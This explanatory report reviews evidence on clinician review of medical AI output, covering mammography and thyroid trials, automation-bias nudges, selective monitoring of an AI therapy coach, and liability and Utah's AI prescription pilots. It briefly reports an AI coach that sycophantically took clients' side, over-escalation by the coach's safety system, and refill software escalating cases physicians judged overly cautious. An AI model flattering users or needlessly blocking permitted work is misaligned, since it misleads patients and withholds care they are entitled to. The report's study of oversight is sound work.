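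If the 93 interval cancers were the 26.2% that standard reading missed, screening found about 262 cancers in the standard-reading group. With 29% more, the AI group had about 338, which gives a sensitivity of about 80%. Radiologists with AI found about 76 more cancers at screening, but their group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the other 65 or so were probably cancers that standard screening would have found in a later round, or that would never have caused symptoms. Finding the first kind early may help the patient, but finding the second leads to unnecessary treatment. The interval-cancer figures don't show how many of each there were.

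MASAI is reassuring about the danger that readers using AI will miss cancers it hasn't marked. In the small British eye-tracking study, readers with AI found far fewer of these cancers. If that had happened in Sweden on the same scale, and the software's marks hadn't made up for it, interval cancers should have increased, but they didn't.

The MASAI trial does not isolate the effect of human review. At least one radiologist read every exam in both groups, so there is no result for the AI alone. The AI group also had fewer readings, and its radiologists saw risk scores and marks on the images, so the trial cannot separate the effects of these three changes. MASAI does show that removing a large share of the human reading need not harm patients if AI takes over part of the work. This is evidence that not every exam needs a second reader, but not that exams can go without a radiologist entirely.

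In MASAI, the software sorted the mammograms and the radiologists still read them. This also differs from most of the 106 experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled in 2024, in which the person and the AI both did the whole task. Only three assigned them separate parts in advance. In the 2026 update, dividing the work was associated with better results for the combination, although Vaccaro and colleagues call that analysis exploratory.

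### A live test without a gain

*Human-AI collaboration for ultrasound diagnosis of thyroid nodules* (Edström, Makouei and colleagues, 2025) tested AI during live examinations at a hospital in Copenhagen. Eight medical students, three junior doctors and nine more experienced ones each scanned the same five patients, one of whom had cancer. For each patient, they classified the nodule, ran a program called S-Detect on an image they chose, and classified the nodule again. The researchers worked out whether each classification called for a biopsy and compared the answer with that of three experts.

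Average accuracy was 69.8% before the AI's input and 69.3% after. In 11 of 90 usable cases, the AI's input changed the biopsy decision, four times from wrong to right and seven times from right to wrong. Students made seven of the changes and the nine experienced doctors made only one, so the experienced doctors' results could hardly have changed.

S-Detect did poorly on the most important case, the cancer, which it classified correctly in only 15% of the scans. It classified a harmless cyst and another benign growth correctly every time. Its accuracy also ranged from 40% to 100% depending on who held the probe, even though the patients and the machines' software were the same.

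Five patients are too few to rule out a useful gain, and one cancer is little evidence of how the program handles cancers in general. Each operator classified the nodules before and after seeing the AI's advice, so the experiment measures how the advice changed their decisions, but not what their review added to the AI. S-Detect's output wasn't detailed enough to derive a biopsy decision, so Edström and colleagues could score it only on whether a nodule was benign or malignant. Its 71.3% therefore can't be compared with the operators' 69%.

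Li and Wang (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* that in live scanning, the operator selects the images the AI receives. The result would therefore still depend a good deal on human judgment even if the operator had no part in the final decision. A test of AI alone would be much easier to define for mammograms, because a technician takes standard views.

### Which studies isolate human review?

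To isolate the effect of clinician review, researchers have to compare reviewed AI output with the same output unreviewed. Most of the studies above instead compare care with AI to care without it.

| Study | Setting | Result for AI alone? | Isolates review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | Written cases | Yes, with the researchers' own prompt | No, physicians may have seen different output |
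| *From Tool to Teammate* | Diagnostic trial | Yes | Partly, since it also changed how physicians and AI worked together |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | Written cases | Yes | Nearly, but physicians answered first and didn't have to approve the AI's answer |
| *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* | Simulated patients | Graded, but dependent on the physician's questions | No |
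| Gommers and colleagues (MASAI) | Real screening | No | No, a radiologist read every exam |
| Edström and colleagues | Live scans of five volunteers | Yes, but on a different outcome | No |

None of these studies had an AI-only group in real care, which would be ethically hard to justify because patients would have no clinician to catch a dangerous mistake. But researchers can keep every patient under a clinician's care, save the AI's output before the clinician sees it, and have independent experts judge both that output and the final decision. The Kenyan newborn-care study saved the AI's output this way but did not have independent experts judge both.

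## Which changes to review have been shown to catch more errors?

Training in AI didn't protect physicians in Pakistan from wrong advice, and highlighted images did little to help clinicians in the United States, so researchers have also tried changing the review itself with warning signals, a different order of work and forced pauses. Some of these changes helped people resist wrong advice, but most of the experiments were small, and in some cases people also rejected correct advice more often.

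### Warning signals

*Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites research by Vasconcelos and colleagues suggesting that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking an answer easier than blindly accepting it. A warning signal could also save effort by showing clinicians which outputs most need checking.

Qazi and colleagues, who ran the earlier trial in Pakistan, tested such a signal in the June 2026 preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The researchers randomly assigned the physicians to see the recommendations either alone or with a nudge, a prompt that leaves people free to decide.

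The trial's registry entry, reproduced by ClinicalTrials.Veeva, describes the two parts of the nudge. The first was an accuracy anchor, a line at the top of the panel giving ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets. Below it, a coloured signal showed how far to trust the recommendation for that particular case. Three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average set the colour:

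- red if it was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy
- orange if it was at or above that level but below 100%
- green if it was 100%.

Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), according to the trial's abstract. The two Pakistani trials used different versions of ChatGPT, so their results aren't directly comparable, but this gain is about half the size of the 14.0-point loss among physicians in the first trial.

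The abstract reports only the average effect over all six cases, not separate effects for faulty and sound recommendations. If the nudge helped only with the three faulty recommendations, it raised scores on those cases by about 15 points. But the same average could come from a gain of about 20 points on the faulty cases and a loss of 5 on the sound ones. It could also come from gains of about 10 on the faulty cases and 5 on the sound ones, if green signals persuaded physicians to accept good advice they would otherwise have rejected. The trial is good evidence that the nudge improved reasoning overall, but the average doesn't show how often physicians caught faulty advice or wrongly overrode sound advice.

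The signal may also work less well on an AI system's own mistakes. The researchers planted the errors, so the three rating models were checking mistakes they might not have made themselves. If ChatGPT-5.1 makes a mistake, GPT-5.1 may well rate it as likely correct, and the other two models may be prone to the same error. The physician could then see a green signal next to a wrong diagnosis.

A larger share of red signals would also be false alarms in a hospital, because errors are rarer there. If the signal turned red for 90% of wrong recommendations and 10% of correct ones, nine out of ten red signals in the trial would mark a real error. In a hospital where 5% of recommendations were wrong, only about a third would.

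### Answering before seeing the AI's advice

Clinicians could also record their own judgement before they see the AI's, so that the AI's answer can't anchor them. Breast screening without AI already follows a similar principle. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* explains that the two radiologists who read an exam typically work independently.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested when to show reviewers the AI's output, using 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. Each checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the image. The other eight recorded their own answers first, then saw the AI's and could revise. The AI was a real system that Mars was considering for use, and its errors occurred naturally. The researchers judged answers against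 the majority view of 10 to 13 radiologists.

The table gives the share of correct answers for the findings radiologists disagreed on least often, where the majority view is most reliable.

| | AI shown at once | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| **AI was right** | 96% | 94% |
| **AI was wrong** | 62% | 66% |

Radiologists who answered first did 4 points better when the AI was wrong and 2 points worse when it was right. With so few participants, both differences could be due to chance. If they are real, answering first improves overall accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. Below that rate, the 2-point loss when the AI is right outweighs the 4-point gain when it is wrong. Mars's system was wrong about 6% of the time across all findings.

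For findings that needed immediate care, the order made little difference to how often radiologists agreed with the AI's warnings (67% when they saw the AI's results at once and 65% when they gave their own answer first). The gap was larger for less urgent findings, at 76% against 65%. The small difference for urgent findings may weaken one reason a hospital might accept a small loss of overall accuracy, which is to catch more dangerous errors.

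The radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's answer changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those that differed from the AI's. The kidney specialists and other physicians who tested GPT-5 also often kept wrong first answers when the AI was right. Answering first may therefore protect clinicians from bad advice partly by making them less responsive to any advice.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compared 46 physicians' answers with and without a language model. When a physician's unaided answer was right and the model's was wrong, the physician kept the right answer only 64.6% of the time. Overall accuracy still rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the model.

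*From Tool to Teammate* tested whether 70 US physicians did better when they saw the opinion of a customised version of GPT-4 before or after giving their own answer. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. But the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, which most directly affect a patient. The AI alone scored higher than the physicians, so it isn't surprising that being more open to its advice helped. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial can't show which order catches more of them.

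Answering before the AI does may add little time. The veterinary radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per image whether or not they answered first. The US physicians took 688 seconds per case when they answered first and 631 when the AI did, but the difference was not significant. After the researchers excluded six physicians who hadn't followed the instructions, the gap grew to 92 seconds and became significant. An extra minute and a half is acceptable for a difficult diagnosis but far too long for a drafted message that takes about a minute to answer.

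In the US trial, physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the AI system along with the case. The researchers had instructed the AI to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's view, but the transcripts suggested that it didn't always do so. An AI that has seen a clinician's answer may repeat the clinician's mistake. A hospital can avoid this by having the software save its own answer before it receives the clinician's.

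Recording first answers is useful even if it doesn't improve decisions, because it lets a hospital count some of the harm from wrong advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes Goddard and colleagues' proposal to measure automation bias by counting how often wrong AI output overturns a correct first judgement. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a study of a computerised diagnostic system in which this happened in 6% of cases. An ordinary log of final decisions alone can't show these reversals.

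### Forcing people to think

Before they had AI, clinicians used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt quick judgements and make themselves consider alternatives. Psychologists call these cognitive forcing functions. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI advice in an online experiment with 199 lay people.

Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient they would replace to reduce the carbohydrates. A simulated AI system identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others got one of three forcing designs, in which they had to click a button to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or answer first and then decide whether to change their answer.

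The first two results columns show how often participants picked the right ingredient. The last column gives approximate values calculated from those two.

| | All questions | AI wrong | AI right (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | 40% |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 56% | 8% | 72% |
| Forcing designs | 57% | 27% | 67% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of correct answers from 8% to 27%. But participants without AI got 49% of the same questions right, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the AI's errors. It also seems to have lowered the share of correct answers by about 5 points when the AI was right, which is why overall accuracy barely changed. Forcing might therefore reduce overall accuracy if the AI were right more often.

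In the same experiment, telling people how confident the AI was when it was unsure did not work significantly better than the explanation alone. The traffic light in the Pakistani trial may be more effective because it is more noticeable, or because three models set it, but the two experiments differ too much to tell.

People tended to prefer the designs that helped them least. The more they trusted the AI and wanted to use the system, the worse they did when its suggestion was wrong. A hospital that chose the review screen its clinicians preferred could therefore end up with the one on which they catch the fewest errors.

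Forcing also seemed to help some people more than others. Among participants who enjoyed demanding mental work, the share who got the whole task right despite wrong advice rose from 2% to 11% with forcing. Among the rest, it rose from 3% to 6%, which was not a statistically significant increase. Doctors may be more like the first group, though perhaps not when they are tired at the end of a shift.

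There is less evidence from clinicians. Some tests had them answer first, which is one of the three designs. Both Pakistani trials resembled the button design, because physicians chose whether to open the AI's advice, and in the first trial wrong advice still did a lot of damage. Neither trial compared the button with advice that appeared automatically, so the button may have helped somewhat. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give language models, notes that some studies found forcing could make automation bias worse, and also mentions alert fatigue among physicians.

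### Reviewing only some of the cases

Selective review sends only uncertain or high-risk outputs to a clinician. The Swedish mammography trial used a milder form, in which every exam still had at least one radiologist. If the other cases have no human reader at all, clinicians can catch only the errors in the cases they receive:

overall catch rate = s × c

Here s is the share of all errors that the selection sends to a reviewer, and c is the share of those that the reviewer catches. If clinicians catch a third of the errors when they review everything, sending them only half of the errors improves on that only if they catch more than two-thirds of those. That may be possible, since they have fewer cases to read and a larger share of those cases contain errors. Selective review also gives clinicians fewer chances to change correct outputs to wrong ones.

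*Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes how Grow Therapy, a US company that connects patients with therapists, oversees an AI coach that clients use between sessions. The paper covers 352,649 conversations over about ten months. No clinician approves the coach's replies before clients see them, so this is human-on-the-loop oversight.

During a conversation, a separate language model checks for signs of danger, such as suicidal thoughts. If it detects a serious concern, the software pauses the conversation, shows the client crisis resources and alerts the therapist. Another model later scores every conversation for quality. Clinicians then review a selection, giving priority to safety events and sampling more heavily from conversations that scored badly or ran unusually long. They also read a random sample of conversations that the software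 did not flag.

In this review, clinicians noticed that the safety system was unnecessarily sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis resources, and the company adjusted the system's thresholds. They also found that the coach too readily took clients' side in conflicts with other people. The company traced this partly to how much of the earlier conversation the model could see, and reduced that amount. A therapist who approved single replies might never have noticed either pattern.

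The paper does not report how many poor conversations the software failed to flag. Clinicians confirmed poor quality about four times as often in flagged conversations as in unflagged ones, but the share of poor conversations that the software flagged also depends on the fraction of all conversations it flagged, which the paper doesn't give. If that fraction were f, the software would have flagged about 4f/(1 + 3f) of the poor conversations.

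| Conversations flagged | Poor conversations flagged | Poor conversations missed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 83% |
| 10% | 31% | 69% |
| 20% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 73% | 27% |

The company could estimate its real miss rate from the random sample of unflagged conversations. Poor quality is also a much milder problem than a missed suicide risk. The paper gives no miss rate for the safety system either. Scult and colleagues say that adjusting the thresholds reduced unnecessary interruptions without making the system worse at detecting real concerns, but they don't publish the figures.

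Three of the five authors work for Grow Therapy, one advises it and one collaborates with it on research, as the paper discloses. They argue that clinicians can't review every output at this scale and that trying to do so might make patients less safe. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion, because its coach could hardly hold live conversations if a clinician had to approve every reply. They base this argument on older vigilance research, not on a comparison of the company's system with full review.

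### Planting errors in routine work

Airports can test baggage screeners continuously. Software inserts artificial images of weapons or explosives into X-rays of real passengers' bags, records whether the screener notices them, and then reveals that they were fake. The airport learns what share of the fake threats screeners catch, and screeners find out which ones they missed.

A hospital could do the same with AI output. The software would occasionally put a wrong dose into a drafted reply or delete an urgent instruction, then check whether the physician fixed it. It would have to correct any remaining planted error before sending the reply. It should also track some drafts known to be correct, because physicians worried about being tested may start changing those too.

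Suppose 40 physicians each review 25 drafts a day, and the software plants an error in 1% of them. At ten planted errors a day, the hospital would need about two working weeks to collect the roughly 96 required to measure the overall catch rate with a margin of error of ten percentage points. Each physician would see only one planted error every four working days, so measuring one physician's catch rate equally precisely would take more than a year. The audit is therefore better suited to judging the review process than individual doctors.

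Planted errors might also improve review directly, because they make errors less rare and give physicians feedback they normally lack. This needs testing, and none of the studies in this section ran such an audit. The study that slipped mammograms with known cancers into a screening service's normal work shows that hospitals can plant test cases, but it tested how radiologists read images, not how they review AI.

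An audit also needs a reliable answer key. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) measured how often people accepted wrong AI output on a set of 50 images. The same answers gave a rate of 15.6% with the original labels, 11.4% after the researchers left out 23 ambiguous images, and 7.8% when they also replaced the labels with an independent radiologist standard. Planting errors avoids much of this problem if someone has checked that the original output was right.

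In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge human oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They distinguish correcting single outputs in real time from systemic oversight, which means looking for problems across many cases. A planted-error audit would be systemic oversight of the real-time reviewers. Their framework helps a hospital decide who should do what, but the paper doesn't test whether using it reduces errors.

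### Tested changes and untested proposals

Other proposals are based on argument. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* suggests that emphasising human accountability and training users on when a system is reliable might prevent automation bias. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* proposes BRACE, a framework meant to keep clinicians reasoning for themselves and judging whether the AI's output is sound.

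Users can also approve of a change that nobody has tested for its effect on errors. In *From Tool to Teammate*, at least 95% of physicians in each of the two AI groups called using the tool a valuable collaborative experience.

| Change | Basis | Effect on errors | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy anchor and coloured signals | Tested with planted errors on 72 physicians | Reasoning scores up 7.6 points over wrong and correct advice together | Effect on correct advice not given separately |
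| Own answer first (Fogliato and colleagues) | Tested on 19 veterinary radiologists | 66% right instead of 62% when the AI was wrong, possibly chance | 94% right instead of 96% when the AI was right; no extra time |
| Forced deliberation (Buçinca and colleagues) | Tested with planted errors on 199 lay people | 27% right instead of 8% when the AI was wrong | About 5 points fewer right when the AI was right; users found it more complex |
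| Selective review of AI coaching (Scult and colleagues) | Company's monitoring data | Flagged conversations poor about four times as often as unflagged ones | Miss rate not reported |
| AI-written comparison of both opinions (*From Tool to Teammate*) | User approval and diagnostic scores | Not tested with planted errors | Up to about a minute and a half more per case when physicians answered first |
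| Planted-error audits of AI review | Argument, based on airport screening | Not tested in these studies | Review time, and software to remove the errors |
| Emphasising accountability (*Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy*) | Argument | Not tested | Unknown |
| BRACE (*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*) | Argument | Not tested | Unknown |

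## Should the rules keep requiring review of every output?

People on both sides of this dispute largely accept that clinicians miss many AI errors. They disagree about whether lawmakers should try to improve case-by-case review or stop depending on it.

### The case against relying on clinicians

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for a person to oversee algorithms used by government, such as those courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. He concluded that people generally can't do what these policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies do harm, because an agency can defend a flawed algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it. He proposed instead that agencies be required to produce evidence that the algorithm is suitable and that the proposed oversight works, and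 then win public approval.

A review requirement could do the same kind of harm in a hospital. Suppose a hospital would accept an error rate of at most 2% if it had to rely on software alone, but buys a tool with a 5% error rate because clinicians will review the output. If the reviewers catch a third of the errors and wrongly change 1% of the correct outputs, about 4.3% of outputs are still wrong, more than twice as many as with the better tool and no review. However, abolishing the requirement wouldn't make hospitals choose more carefully, so Green's proposal depends on the evidence test that would replace the requirement.

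Toro-Tobon and colleagues object in the *BMJ* that "clinician in the loop" shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. They argue it lets developers deploy AI quickly while doctors already short of time become the final guarantors of systems whose workings they can't inspect. Unlike a developer, who can correct the software for everyone, a doctor can only correct one output at a time.

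Defenders of review can reply that a legislature could make developers pay for their software's errors and still require clinicians to check for them. Their argument is stronger where developers have few duties. Toro-Tobon and colleagues note that the generative AI used in primary care is often general-purpose and unregulated, so the doctor's review may be the patient's only safeguard.

In *Who's really in the loop?* (*Lancet*, 2026), Abulibdeh and colleagues call human oversight more symbolic than protective. One of their reasons is that a neutral reviewer who sees one patient at a time can't detect harm to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. For example, a tool might work well for women overall and for older people overall but poorly for older women from one minority, and a clinician might see only a few such patients a year. Abulibdeh and colleagues want organisations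 that design and deploy AI to bear more of the liability and communities to have the authority to suspend harmful systems.

They also consider constant human review unrealistic, and possibly dangerous, in poorer countries where clinicians have very large patient loads. The Kenyan newborn-care study gives a reason to be cautious about removing review there, because about a tenth of the AI recommendations that specialists checked were incorrect and only the health workers could stop them. Review was also more than "symbolic" in some of the experiments, since physicians caught about a third of the planted errors in drafted messages and London doctors stopped most of the extreme doses.

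Price (2026), in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, argues that physicians are poorly prepared for their current role in governing AI. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, he thinks most lack the expertise or time. One of his examples is an algorithm that detected pneumonia well at the hospital where its developers built it but failed at others because it had learned features of the original hospital's surroundings. A doctor checking a single X-ray would have had little chance of discovering this.

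For now, Price would keep clinicians in the loop but give them clear, limited roles, with training and monitoring. In the long term, he wants the FDA and medical organisations to test how AI systems perform with minimal clinician oversight, so that places with few doctors can use them. Experts would then check random samples of the output.

Many hospitals aren't ready to take over this work. Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026), in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, find that many health systems lack the expertise to anticipate AI's risks and that nobody has clear responsibility for monitoring the tools. Patients often don't know a tool was involved, so they can't report its mistakes. Price himself acknowledges that smaller hospitals often lack the staff for local oversight. If lawmakers dropped the review requirement before anyone could run the spot checks, some tools would have no effective oversight.

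### What review can add

A clinician may have information the software lacks. The American College of Physicians points out that even a refill request can be the first sign that a patient is getting worse or reacting badly to a drug. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gives the example of a patient who mentions a headache or a rash while renewing a prescription. The clinician has to work out whether the drug caused it.

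This argument depends on who the reviewer is. A patient's regular doctor may remember last month's kidney test, but a doctor whom the AI company employs to approve its output may see only the information the AI collected, and would then lack whatever information the AI lacks. Even in ordinary care, covering clinicians often approve refills from a queue with little individual review, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), although precise national data are scarce.

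The surveys of patients and consumers show that patients, too, tend to want a person in charge. In *Cautious optimism*, a study of public views on medical AI, one participant wanted a human always in the loop in healthcare, for accountability. Another worried about AI deciding alone but added, "that is the point of having the system, not so?"

A legislature could respect this preference without requiring review for everyone. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* proposes letting patients question an AI recommendation and obtain human review. EU data protection law already gives people a right to human intervention in some fully automated decisions, and *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right* applies that right to medicine. However, patients who don't suspect a mistake have no reason to ask for review, so such a right is better at protecting choice than at catching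 errors.

Even a modest catch rate prevents some harm. If 5% of outputs are wrong, each review takes one minute, and reviewers catch a third of the errors, a clinician spends about an hour reviewing for each error corrected. That hour is easy to justify if the typical error is a dangerous dose, but not if it is a clumsy sentence. If only 1% of outputs are wrong, each correction takes about five hours, and the hospital might prevent more harm by having clinicians use that time to see patients.

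### Who is liable?

Under American malpractice law, a doctor's liability depends mainly on whether they gave standard care, meaning the care that a competent doctor in the same field would normally give. *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) applies this test to AI advice. The table shows the likely result for the doctor.

| AI's advice | Doctor accepts it | Doctor overrides it |
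|---|---|---|
| Wrong, but standard care | Patient harmed, doctor probably not liable | No harm, no liability |
| Wrong, and not standard care | Patient harmed, doctor probably liable | No harm, no liability |
| Right, and standard care | No harm, no liability | Patient harmed, doctor probably liable |
| Right, but not standard care | No harm, no liability | Patient harmed, doctor probably not liable |

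The doctor can't tell at the time whether the advice is right, but usually knows whether it is standard. The legally safest course is therefore to give standard care whatever the AI recommends. This incentive protects patients from strange and dangerous advice, but also discourages doctors from accepting unusual advice that is better than standard care.

Juries may not reason this way. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 US adults to judge doctors in invented cases. Doctors who accepted an AI's advice to give standard care faced less risk of liability than those who rejected it. Doctors who rejected advice to give nonstandard care, and gave standard care instead, got no similar protection. Overriding the software may therefore be riskier in court than the table suggests.

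Fear of liability can also push doctors towards unnecessary tests. Toro-Tobon and colleagues point out that the endocrinologist who overrides the AI's cancer warning could be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the nodule turns out to be malignant. A lawyer could show the jury a record of the doctor dismissing the warning. A patient who has an unnecessary biopsy is much less likely to sue. The threat of liability may therefore lead the doctor to order a biopsy even though she correctly judges the nodule to be benign, which is a harmful override of her own judgment.

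The threat of liability could also make reviewers more careful, but only as far as their working conditions allow. A hospital decides how many drafts a physician has to check in an hour, so making the hospital liable would give it a reason to allow more time or buy a better tool. Developers in the EU face more liability under Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the revised law on defective products. It treats software as a product and lets injured people claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

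### Review with conditions attached

Van de Sande and colleagues take a position between the critics and the defenders. They would keep human judgment as a safeguard, but only if the people exercising it have knowledge, time, authority and a practical ability to intervene. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* explains that their framework applies these four conditions from a tool's purchase to its retirement, so that safety doesn't depend on individual vigilance.

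Applying the time condition could change which tools are worth buying. If a physician receives 50 drafted replies a day and a proper check takes three minutes, review takes two and a half hours. A hospital that allowed that much time for review might find that the drafts save no time.

The four conditions don't guarantee that reviewers will catch errors. The physicians trained in AI in the first Pakistani trial met the conditions reasonably well, and faulty advice still lowered their scores. Hospitals that adopt the framework would still need to measure what share of errors their reviewers catch.

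### Eye screening without a reader

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and cause blindness. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to detect this damage from photographs of the eye without a clinician interpreting them. Staff at a primary care office take the photographs, and the software recommends either a visit to an eye specialist or another test in 12 months, unless the images are too poor to use.

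Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) report the main test in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten sites. The system found about 87% of the people with more than mild retinopathy and correctly cleared about 91% of the others.

If 200 of 1,000 patients have the disease, the system finds 174 of them and misses 26. It also refers about 72 healthy people to a specialist, who can correct the mistake. The 26 missed patients get no human check and may wait a year for the next test. But a family doctor usually couldn't judge the images, and many people with diabetes skip their specialist eye exams. If only half of the patients would have gone to a specialist, even one who made no mistakes would have found just 100 cases. On these assumptions, the system finds more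 disease unless at least 87% of the patients would have gone to a specialist.

This is good evidence for Price's view that software can work without a clinician's review, but the task is unusually narrow. The images are standardised, there are only two recommendations, and expert readers could establish the right answer for the trial. A drafted reply to a patient meets none of these conditions.

Autonomous screening can also make clear who is responsible. In *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI* (2020), Abràmoff, Tobey and Char argue that a system's creator should accept liability for harm when clinics use it as intended. Abràmoff founded the company that makes IDx-DR, so his own business would bear that liability. Because no doctor reviews the output, this arrangement largely resolves Toro-Tobon and colleagues' complaint about responsibility.

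### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is testing whether AI can renew prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. In January 2026 it announced a pilot with Doctronic, whose software checks a patient's prescription history, asks clinical questions, and then either recommends a renewal or refers the case to a physician. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal law don't technically allow this, but Utah waived the requirements and the FDA has signalled that it won't intervene.

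The pilot covers about 190 common drugs for long-term conditions. The software can't start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. In its reply to the state's medical board, Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the state describes three phases:

- A licensed physician approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- A clinician reviews renewals soon after the software has issued them.
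- Clinicians check only a random sample.

Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that the pilot's first phase covers 250 patients and the next covers 1,000. Healthesystems gives the same numbers and adds that physicians will review every decision in the second phase, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample only 10% of cases in that phase. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* refers instead to the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. In all four accounts, physicians review the early cases. The pilot was still in its first phase seven months after launch, so the renewals without doctors described in early headlines had not yet begun.

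In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. They warned that patients who keep refilling a drug without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused, saying the programme was already safe because a physician was reviewing every refill, but the critics question how effective that review is.

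TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the results for the first five months. The table converts the percentages into numbers per 1,000 requests.

| AI's decision | Physician's view | Requests per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend renewal | Agreed | 655 |
| Recommend renewal | Wanted more information | 65 |
| Escalate to a physician | Agreed | 193 |
| Escalate to a physician | Overly cautious | 87 |

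Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. Fierce Healthcare reports that a second physician reviewed the cases in which the first wanted more information, and at least one of the two approved 97% of the renewals. This second review could only raise the agreement rate, because nobody rechecked the renewals that the first physician had approved.

In the remaining 3%, or about 22 per 1,000 requests, neither physician was satisfied with the information. If all 22 were unsuitable and the first reviewers caught only a third of unsuitable renewals, the real number would be about 66 per 1,000. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they couldn't object to the result of a kidney test that wasn't included. The sample was small, and the state has started an independent review.

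After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents. This is mildly reassuring, but 250 renewals are too few to rule out rare serious errors. Even if physicians reviewed all 250 perfectly and found no serious errors, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2% at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, 10,000 renewals would include about 120 serious errors.

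In another Utah pilot, with the company Legion Health, the Utah Department of Commerce requires physician agreement with more than 98% of the first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000. That allows at most four disagreements and then at most nine. Doctronic's 91% would fall well short if the state counted agreement in the same way. But a physician who approved everything without reading it would produce 100% agreement, so the target works only if reviewers are careful, which seeded errors would help to show.

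The pilot has also exposed gaps in liability. Doctronic claimed in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In May 2026 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) leaves patients' legal remedies in place, and Becker's Hospital Review reports that the company has malpractice insurance for the AI. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, still finds the contract unclear about what Doctronic would owe an injured patient. She also warns of "scope creep", in which a company changes an approved tool without equally close scrutiny.

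Utah announced three more clinical pilots in October 2026. They cover refills, pelvic floor therapy and acne treatment (Holland & Knight, *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots*, 2026). In the acne pilot, run by Nolla Health, the software chooses among eight creams and gels. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), a physician reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance and those for the next 400 in weekly batches afterwards. After that, a physician checks at least 10% once a month.

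If the physician checks 10% of prescriptions, nine out of ten wrong ones will receive no review, and the patient may already have used the cream by the time the tenth is checked. The monthly check can still reveal a mistake that the software keeps making. That may be enough for acne creams, whose likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. It would be a much weaker safeguard for blood thinners, for which Utah's AI office wants Doctronic to screen patients for bleeding before every refill.

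### Facts and responsibility

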